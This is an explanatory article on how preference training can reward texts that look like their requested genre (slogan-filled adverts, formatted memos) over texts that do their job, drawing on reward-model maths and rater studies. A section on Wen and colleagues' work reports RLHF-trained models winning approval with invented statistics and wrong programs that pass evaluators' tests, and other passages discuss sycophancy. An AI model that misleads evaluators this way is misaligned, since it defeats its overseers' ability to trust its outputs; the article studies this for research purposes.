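# Rewarding AI outputs for resembling the requested genre rather than doing its job

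## What does it mean to reward a text for its genre rather than its job?

Companies that build language models train and rank them partly by asking people, called raters, which of two outputs is better. Raters may favour the output that looks more like the requested kind of text, even when the other serves that text's purpose better.

Suppose a bookshop owner asks a model for an advertisement and gets two drafts. One reads "Unleash your imagination! A world of stories awaits! Your next great adventure starts HERE!" The other reads "All second-hand paperbacks £1 until six tonight. The plumber needs the back room tomorrow." Anyone would recognise the first draft as an advertisement, but it would suit any bookshop on any day. The second hardly sounds like advertising, but it gives a passer-by a reason to come in before six. It might still fail, and a rater can't know which draft works better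 without seeing the shop's takings, which raters never do.

Slogans and exclamation marks are genre markers, surface features typical of a kind of text. Functional quality is how well a text does its job, which here is bringing people into the shop. Genre-conformity bias is the habit of rating a text higher because of its genre markers when its functional quality is no better. The label is for convenience, since researchers have mostly studied parts of the problem under other names.

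### From a choice to a trained model

The rater's choice matters because developers use it to train the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data, which record which of two outputs a rater chose, and fit a reward model to those data. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher numbers.

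The usual bridge from choices to numbers is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A about a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

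Much of a rater's judgment is lost when it is recorded as a preference. Some developers ask raters to mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that they still reduce the mark to "chosen" or "rejected". A chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The record usually leaves out the rater's reason too. If one rater picks the slogans because they sound like advertising and another because they would honestly draw a crowd, their entries are identical. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the score ends up representing whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using.

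There is a further difficulty, which a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), sets out in general form: comparisons can reveal only those parts of a reward that differ between the two answers. A toy case shows why this matters for genre. Let m measure how thickly a text carries genre markers and f how well it works, counting in f any help that the markers themselves give. Let the score be a·m + b·f. The choice between A and B then depends on

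a(m_A − m_B) + b(f_A − f_B).

Genre-conformity bias means that *a*, the credit given to genre markers beyond what they contribute to the job, is positive. Suppose that in every pair, the draft with more markers is also better at the job, by the same amount. Then no number of comparisons can separate *a* from *b*, the credit given for doing the job, because the data determine only their sum. A reward model that fits the data perfectly may therefore put all its weight on markers, and so have the bias, even though every rater cared only about function.

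Training can enlarge a small error in the reward. Lambert says the reward signal is at best a proxy for what developers want and warns that models over-optimise it. A language model can easily add an exclamation mark, but it needs facts about the shop to give readers a reason to come before six.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. In mathematics and much of programming, developers can check answers automatically and reward correct ones directly. They cannot readily check an advertisement or a poem this way, so they rely more on preferences for such writing. These preferences can come from people or from LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs in place of a person. Public leaderboards such as Arena also rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

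### Markers, jobs and neighbouring biases

A text's job depends on its genre. An advertisement should bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away, and its typical features are slogans, superlatives and a call to act now. A lawyer who asks for a legal memo should learn from it how the law applies to the facts of the case and how certain that answer is. The memo's typical features are formal phrasing, numbered headings and citations. A code comment should help the next programmer understand the code and change it safely. A comment that only restates the next line of code in English looks like a comment but doesn't help that programmer.

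Rhyme, metre and line breaks are familiar markers of a poem, but its job, so far as it has one, is to give a reader an experience worth having, perhaps more than once. Poems are the awkward case because it is hard to see how anyone could test for that except by reading them.

Raters also have preferences that apply to any kind of text and overlap with genre-conformity bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models and LLM judges may overvalue: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 examples from a widely used collection of preference data, when only one of two answers had list-like structure, human raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time.

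Changing the request can help distinguish a general preference from a genre-bound one. If raters respond to genre, they should reward rhyme in a poem but not in a memo, whereas a preference for length should appear in both. Flattery depends on who is reading. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with a user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Jargon can fit both categories. In a memo, "notwithstanding the foregoing" is both a difficult phrase and a genre marker, so a study that only counts difficult phrases cannot show which quality raters rewarded. Typicality bias, a preference for text that a language model rates as more probable when quality is equal, will often coincide with genre-conformity bias, because people expect slogans in an advertisement.

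### The case for convention

Many features of a text that look superficial serve a purpose. In *Genre Analysis* (1990), the linguist John Swales defined a genre by the communicative purposes its members share. On his account, as the survey chapter *Genre in Linguistic Traditions* sets out, those purposes shape a text's structure, content and style. His best-known example is the introduction to a research article, in which the author establishes a territory, then a niche within it, and then occupies the niche. A reader who meets these moves in the usual order quickly learns why the article exists. The headings in a legal memo similarly help a busy partner find the answer quickly. A rater who favours the conventional memo may therefore be recognising a memo that works. Lambert offers a related defence of chatbots' style, which he regards as intertwined with the information they convey.

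This objection invalidates any study that treats a preference for headings as evidence of the problem, but it does not excuse a memo whose headings sit above paragraphs that answer a different question. Following a genre's conventions is a fault only when it earns credit without helping the text do its job, so f in the toy formula includes any help the genre markers give.

People were writing texts that had a genre's form but didn't do its job long before language models existed. In *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, Miller (2014) recalls the environmental impact statements that a 1969 law required US federal agencies to write. By 1975 the agencies had produced about 10,000, all with the same label, form and legal purpose. Critics found that the statements had too little substance to support a decision, yet were too long and full of uninterpreted data. By the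 end of 1977, litigants had filed 938 lawsuits under the law. Miller, a scholar of rhetoric, concluded that the early statements were not a rhetorical genre, because their shared form and their content had never combined into an action that readers could make sense of.

Functional quality is harder to define than a one-line job description suggests. Swales and Inger Askehave later accepted that a genre has multiple, layered purposes, some of which institutions will not officially acknowledge. A legal memo may also serve to protect the lawyer who wrote it, and an advertisement may also serve to please the shop's owner. A rater who judges a text by a purpose the researcher didn't list will look biased, but may not be.

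### Workslop

*Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, by the coaching company BetterUp, defines "workslop" as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. In September 2025 BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers, and about 40 per cent reported receiving workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that they lost an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to each instance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*. In later surveys by the same partners, BetterUp put the share at 44 per cent among Canadian desk workers.

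These are self-reports, and BetterUp promotes its own platform on the page that presents the US figures. The survey question, which Collins (2025) quotes in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, was also loosely worded. It covered work that looks complete but is "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort", so a memo that did its job but seemed lazy would count. Collins also objects that the researchers didn't ask about good AI-assisted work or bad work by people, so the survey cannot show that AI made anything worse.

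Still, other workers describe the same thing. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9 per cent, reported that AI had moved work on to the recipient. One complained of polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, name superficial competence as a typical property of AI slop, meaning that it displays skill that once took real expertise but has little substance. Their examples include work memos with good grammar. A polished memo used to be at least weak evidence of a careful author because polish took effort, but it is weaker evidence now.

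None of this measures genre-conformity bias directly. The recipients discovered that a memo lacked substance because they had a task to finish. A rater comparing two memos on a screen has no such task and may never notice the problem.

### How a study could detect the bias

Researchers can look for the bias by changing a text's genre markers while keeping its function the same, by comparing experts' ratings with laypeople's, or by comparing ratings with measured outcomes.

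The most direct approach is to change the markers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their five general features. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result back, so that both answers in the pair carried traces of machine rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for the human raters and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward model scored them higher, a gap that the toy formula allows. The exception was structure, on which people and reward models mostly agreed. Code permits cleaner edits, because renaming a variable doesn't change what a program computes. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that LLM judges that had correctly called a program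 wrong would accept the same program after superficial changes. Longer variable names and self-affirming comments were among the changes that typically improved the verdict.

The weak point is "holding function fixed", because changing a text's genre markers can also change how well it works. Adding headings to a memo, for example, may help its reader, in which case a higher rating is not an error. Such experiments also don't show how often raters see two ordinary outputs that differ in little besides their markers.

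Comparing experts, who are trained in the kind of text being judged, with lay raters, who are not, avoids the need for artificial edits. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing to 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the quality of the human writers' prose, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where anything below 1 favours the human text. General readers leaned towards the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82. They also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 for agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

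That is a large difference, but it does not show which group is right. The general readers may have been fooled by prose that only sounds literary. But fiction is mostly for general readers, and the experts may agree because they were taught the same conventions. Expert opinion counts for more on a legal memo, where an expert can point to the case that the memo got wrong.

The remaining approach is an outcome check, which puts the text to use and measures the result. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 300 mathematics and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans from a language model. Participants predicted which plan would help more, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer the question with it. Because a skilled person may succeed with a poor plan, the researchers used item response theory, a method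 from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. A plan counted as more helpful if it made the same question easier to answer quickly and correctly.

Preferences predicted the more helpful plan with an accuracy below 0.63, not far above chance. Shorter plans and plans that echoed the question's wording tended to win votes without helping more. The reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested also scored the preferred plans above the helpful ones.

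Testing whether a text does its job requires choosing an outcome to measure. A correct answer within three minutes is a fair test of a plan, but clicks are a doubtful test of an advertisement if the shop needs sales, and a poem has no obvious outcome to measure. A gap between ratings and results also does not show what caused it. Brevity or borrowed wording could produce such a gap, and neither is a marker of any particular genre. To attribute the gap to genre, researchers would have to vary the genre's markers as well as measure the outcome.

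## Why would raters favour the more typical text, and what does training do with it?

Raters judge the bookshop's two drafts without seeing the sales each would bring in. The shop is unlikely to run both, so at least one draft will probably never have any sales to judge by. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training chatbots that advise customers, warns about collecting feedback before the outcome is known. Developers record how satisfied the user is at the time, not whether the user's decision turned out well, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by raising expectations. The paper proposes showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before they rate the chatbot.

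Raters are also short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that public feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgment. People in a hurry tend to replace a hard question with an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. A rater might judge whether an output looks right instead of whether it will work. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in a pilot study in which students with Python experience had to decide whether programs were correct. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so in practice they were checking whether the program handled easy cases.

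Familiar text has a further advantage because people process it easily. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects four relevant findings from psychology. People come to like what they have met often. What comes easily to mind seems more likely to them, and what reads easily seems truer and better. They also examine information less critically when it fits a mental model they already hold. This last finding is the closest to genre, since a reader who knows how legal memos usually go may read one less critically when it has the usual headings. But all four findings come from general psychology, and ease of reading is often a real merit, so they are a reason to look for a bias in preference data but don't show how large it is.

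### Ratings made up on the spot

Raters may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings reflect either a preference the rater formed only when asked or no preference at all. They start from older research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, or chose option A over option B and then gave B a higher number.

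They looked for the same signs in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which impression came first. In a second dataset, people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

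A rater who has a minute to form an opinion of an advertisement will rely on whatever stands out, and slogans are written to stand out. This is an inference, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether raters rely on genre markers. Unstable ratings also need not be biased, since raters who were simply guessing would make the difference between two drafts harder to detect without favouring either. But the study did find that inconsistent ratings can lean one way, as the less consistent half of raters in the second dataset gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably judge stably when one answer is clearly better, which may be true of many comparisons of ordinary text.

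### A reward for being probable

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea about familiarity into a formula. They suppose that raters' choices reflect a reward of the form

r(y) = q(y) + α · log p(y)

where y is a text written in answer to some prompt, q(y) is its true quality and p(y) is the probability that a base model gives it. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant, so p is a rough measure of how usual the text would be after that prompt. If α is zero, raters care only about quality. If α is positive, they have a typicality bias. The formula resembles a·m + b·f from the previous section, with log-probability in place of the amount of genre markers.

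To estimate α, they needed pairs of answers that did not differ in quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the formula that links hidden scores to choices, and found that the more probable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more probable than its rival had about a 59 per cent chance of being rated more helpful.

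However, the answers were matched on correctness, and helpfulness also depends on qualities such as clarity and completeness. If more probable answers are also clearer, part of α reflects raters recognising better writing. Four other datasets support the HelpSteer result, but more weakly. In them, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but most had no separate correctness scores to match on, and in one of them GPT-4 chose the preferred answers.

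A long text is almost always less probable than a short one, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated α using the average log-probability per token. This is a sensible way to compare answers of different lengths, but it causes a problem when the estimate is used in the next formula.

### From a lean to a landslide

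Preference training does not simply maximise reward. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the base model. Write t(y) for the trained model's probability of text y. Training then seeks the t that maximises

average of r(y) − β · average of log(t(y) / p(y))

with both averages taken over texts that the trained model writes. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far t has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving.

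The two averages combine into one:

−β · average of log( t(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

Dividing p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) by its sum over all texts turns it into a probability distribution and changes the whole expression only by a constant. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between t and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible t is proportional to p(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward with its typicality term gives

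t(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

When α is zero, two equally good texts keep the odds they had in the base model, but any positive α raises those odds to a power greater than one.

Suppose a typical poem and an unusual one are equally good, but the base model is four times as likely to write the typical one. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the typical poem's reward is higher by 0.6 × log 4, or about 0.83, so raters choose it about 70 per cent of the time. The exponent is 1 + 0.6/0.1 = 7, so training turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4^7 to 1, or about 16,000 to 1. The trained model would almost never write the unusual poem, even though raters preferred it about 30 per cent of the time.

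If the unusual poem were better by half a point of reward, raters without the bias would choose it 62 per cent of the time, but the trained model would still write the typical poem about 110 times as often. If the unusual poem were better by 1.5 points, the model would write it about 200 times as often as the typical one. Typicality therefore matters most when many answers are about equally good, which is more common with poems and stories than with arithmetic.

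The figure of 16,000 assumes that the reward model captures the raters' choices exactly, that the same base model defines both typicality and the penalty, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers usually begin preference training from a model they have already taught to follow instructions, and they may stop well short of the optimum. The figure also depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the same lean among raters would give odds of only about 9 to 1.

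Averaging per token matters even more. The derivation uses the probability of the whole text, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a text of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). For two 100-token poems, the exponent is 1.06. Raters would be almost evenly split between them, and training would move the odds from 4 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. Whole poems often differ in probability by far more than a factor of four, so the effect may not be negligible. But the HelpSteer estimate alone does not show that training would overwhelmingly favour the more typical text. The derivation does show that a perfect reward model would not remove the bias, because it would reproduce α along with everything else in the raters' choices.

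Trained models do repeat themselves. Asked for a story beginning "He was still in the building", a model in Zhang and colleagues' examples twice wrote about a Detective Miller searching a warehouse. But models retain much of their variety. When the researchers asked for several answers at once, with a probability for each, the poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. The gains were larger in more capable models.

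### Where the narrowing happens

If raters' taste for typical text were the main cause of predictable writing, models' writing should become predictable when developers train them on preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, checked this in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

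The model at each stage wrote very short stories for ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability by running every story through the other family's base model and averaging the surprise per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that model gave the token. Stories from the trained models were less surprising than those from their base models, and nearly all of the drop came at supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation, if anything, made the drop slightly smaller, from 9.2 to 7.0 per cent in OLMo-2 and from 24.9 to 24.0 per cent in Zephyr. Preference training did keep changing the stories, but it made them more probable under the family's own final model, not under an outside model. This is some evidence against the typicality account, at least as an explanation of these two families.

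Other work disagrees about which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review evidence that the stage varies between model families. Their own experiments show that narrowing isn't inevitable. On programming problems, some of the starting models produced more varied solutions than people did, and others less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved both groups towards the human level. Typicality bias may well contribute to narrow writing, but it isn't the only possible cause.

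Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training, which made the models' own writing more predictable, makes them prefer predictable writing when they act as LLM judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. With length held fixed, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, though the data cannot rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

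That counts against a simple feedback loop in which a trained model, used as a judge, rewards the predictability it acquired as a writer. It does not refute Zhang and colleagues, whose derivation concerns what a model writes and whose raters were people. The evidence covers two model families at one small size, and every pair compared stories from different training stages, which makes a preference for predictability hard to separate from a preference for a particular stage. The wording of the question mattered more than predictability did. Every model reliably preferred an intact story to the same words in random order when asked which was "better", but no trained model did so when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time.

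The two researchers then tried to build a cleaner test, using pairs of stories from one model that differed in predictability but not in quality. They failed because several of the less predictable stories were incoherent. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample was very small, and the researchers had picked four of the pairs for their extreme differences. Still, the result makes the HelpSteer estimate harder to interpret as pure bias, since raters may choose probable text partly because it is more coherent.

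### Typical is not the same as generic to the genre

Typicality is only a proxy for genre conformity. The probability a base model assigns to a text reflects everything that makes the text easy to predict, including common words, simple grammar and repetition, and most of that is unrelated to genre. Some genre markers may even lower the probability. For example, an elaborate rhyme scheme makes a poem look more like a poem, but it can force the writer to use unlikely words.

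In the bookshop's case, the text that better fits the genre is probably also the more probable one, since the slogans are easier to predict than the mention of the plumber. Particulars such as prices, names and deadlines are hard to predict in general, and they are often what makes a text useful, so a preference for probable text could easily favour less useful text. But α is a single number estimated on answers to general requests. To show that genre is responsible, researchers would need to vary the genre markers while keeping probability fixed.

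### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues had earlier tested more directly whether training on human approval can raise approval without improving the outputs. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. They trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then had people judge outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

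Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general public preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
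| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they were not slacking. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. In the programming task, the trained models' wrong programs more often passed the students' own tests. Those programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so they won approval without looking more like good code. The study is therefore evidence that outputs can win approval without doing their job, but only the reading task hints that a convincing manner contributed much to that approval.

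*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found that the training code for the reading experiments cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. It estimates that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so the language model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. With the passages cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

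The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgments. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. The criticism doesn't change the fact that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained, but it casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces such models.

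A reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater without the shop's takings, and training against it improved the argument but not the answer. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reading task by supplying the passage, but a developer who asks raters to compare two new advertisements can't supply the takings because the advertisements haven't run yet.

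## Do raters in general reward surface over substance?

Studies that cover many kinds of request can't establish how people rate advertisements, but they can show whether raters tend to notice substance at all. Most of those from before 2025 found raters rewarding surface over substance, while the largest recent one found that raters more often reward substance. The early studies are dated because they tested models far weaker than current ones, but some still have the advantage that the researchers knew exactly which answers were wrong.

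### Translation in 2021

Translation is a useful starting point because it has a well-defined job, which is to give the reader the meaning of the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) studied ten sets of news translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. Most were produced by machines and the rest by human translators. Crowd raters and professional translators both scored the sentences from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found as major or minor, and a major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one.

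On the Chinese articles, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation, whether they used the scale or marked errors. The crowd's average scores for the ten sets were close, though, ranging only from 4.83 to 5.11.

For the German articles, linguists had reworded one human translation as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. That would be another case of people replacing a hard question with an easier one. It would not be genre-conformity bias, because literal wording makes a translated article read less like a German news article.

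The crowd's scores may also have been noisier, since each sentence had one crowd rating but three professional ones. The standard for accuracy was the professionals' own judgment, and nobody tested whether readers of the translations got the facts right.

### Chatbot answers in 2023

By 2023 several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the copies were nearly as good as the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own copies and had about 70 crowd workers compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

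Results on tests of ability were different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger of two models scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without this training did so 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its content was completely wrong.

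If "chatbot answer" counts as a genre, this comes close to genre-conformity bias. But the untrained models often failed to follow instructions, so the workers were partly rewarding a real improvement. The ratings and test scores also come from different questions, so we don't know how many of the 255 answers were wrong. Lists alone probably don't explain the high ratings, because the ratings soon levelled off as the copies received more training data, while the copies kept matching ChatGPT's lists more often. A confident tone might explain them, since nearly all the copies' answers already had one when the ratings levelled off.

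In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted flaws in answers so that they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, with or without factual errors or language mistakes. 377 crowd workers, 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, and two LLM judges chose between versions. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that works like the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen.

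| Version of the answer | Crowd | "Experts" | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

A long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58 per cent of the time under the crowd's ratings, but the correct one would win about 69 per cent of the time under the experts' ratings. Halving an answer's length lowered its crowd rating by between 72 and 121 points, depending on the version, whereas major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

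A second round of the study suggests that many crowd workers hadn't checked the answers for accuracy, not that they cared more about length than truth. When Wu and Aji asked for a separate judgment of accuracy, the crowd still rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally, at 963 and 955. The separate question did help GPT-4. When asked for one overall judgment, it had preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, but it ranked the short correct answers higher on accuracy alone.

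The study is weaker evidence about expertise than the label "expert" suggests. Its experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries, which doesn't make them fact-checkers, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Raters who prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one may also be responding partly to substance, since the longer answer may be more useful. Wu and Aji left out the writing questions because they thought judgments of creative writing were too subjective, so the study covers none of the genres where the bias would matter most.

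### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used prompts closer to those genres, asking for news summaries, how-to answers and product descriptions. The product descriptions are similar to the bookshop's advertisement. One group of crowd raters scored each output overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

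Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. This may be partly because the regression used only the errors raters spotted, and they missed many others.

The number of errors raters missed depended on the output's tone. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, then checked a subset of the outputs themselves.

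| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs had the most errors, but raters reported the fewest in them, even though they had been told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers' own error rates probably rest on about 60 outputs per row, so the exact figures could easily shift, but the gap between the two columns in the last row is too wide to be due to the small sample.

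Raters also liked assertive text more. Across outputs, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, because a good answer may seem more confident. Their data suggest that people's judgment of one quality can affect their judgment of another. They sometimes showed raters an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although their facts were no worse.

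Assertiveness is a genre marker in a product description and much less of one in a news summary. Hosking and colleagues pooled their three kinds of text when they reported the effect of tone. Separate results for each kind could have shown whether raters forgive assertiveness everywhere or only where the genre calls for it.

### HUMAINE

The strongest evidence against a general preference for surface comes from HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Participants in Britain and the United States chat with two anonymous models about a subject they choose, sending every message to both models for at least three turns. They then pick a winner, or call a tie, on four qualities and overall. An LLM judge later scores the transcripts to help explain the votes.

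Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, analyses 50,769 decisive votes from a study with 23,707 participants and 51 models. It counts a win as one of substance if the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and as one of surface if the less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Substance wins outnumbered surface wins by 2.49 to 1 (95 per cent interval 2.39 to 2.60).

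Prolific also estimated how each quality changes an answer's odds of winning, after adjusting for each model's overall strength. A lead of one standard deviation in achieving the user's goal raised the odds by 28 per cent. The same lead in flattery raised them by 12 per cent, and in length it lowered them by 4 per cent. Flattery had almost no correlation with achieving the goal, so the preference for it looks like a small but real bias. Answers that expressed an appropriate degree of doubt did slightly worse than more confident ones, which is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' findings.

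These participants may have done better than the crowd workers of 2023 because they had chosen the subject, so they knew what they wanted from the answer and could ask a follow-up question when they didn't get it. A hired rater comparing two memos for a stranger has neither advantage. HUMAINE is therefore good evidence about people using a chatbot, but weaker evidence about people rating finished documents. The bookshop owner, for example, might enjoy discussing advertising with a model and still choose the wrong advertisement.

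The measure of substance is a bigger worry, because the score for achieving the user's goal came from an LLM judge rather than from anything the user went on to do. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* showed that superficial changes to a program can mislead such judges, and *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that writing style also sways them when they assess research ideas. If the judge in HUMAINE mistook a polished answer for an effective one, a win on surface would be counted as a win on substance. Prolific itself calls its surface scores proxies. The judge gave top marks for helpfulness and completeness to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, yet participants ranked those models in the bottom half. We can't tell from the data whether people passed over better answers or the judge overrated them.

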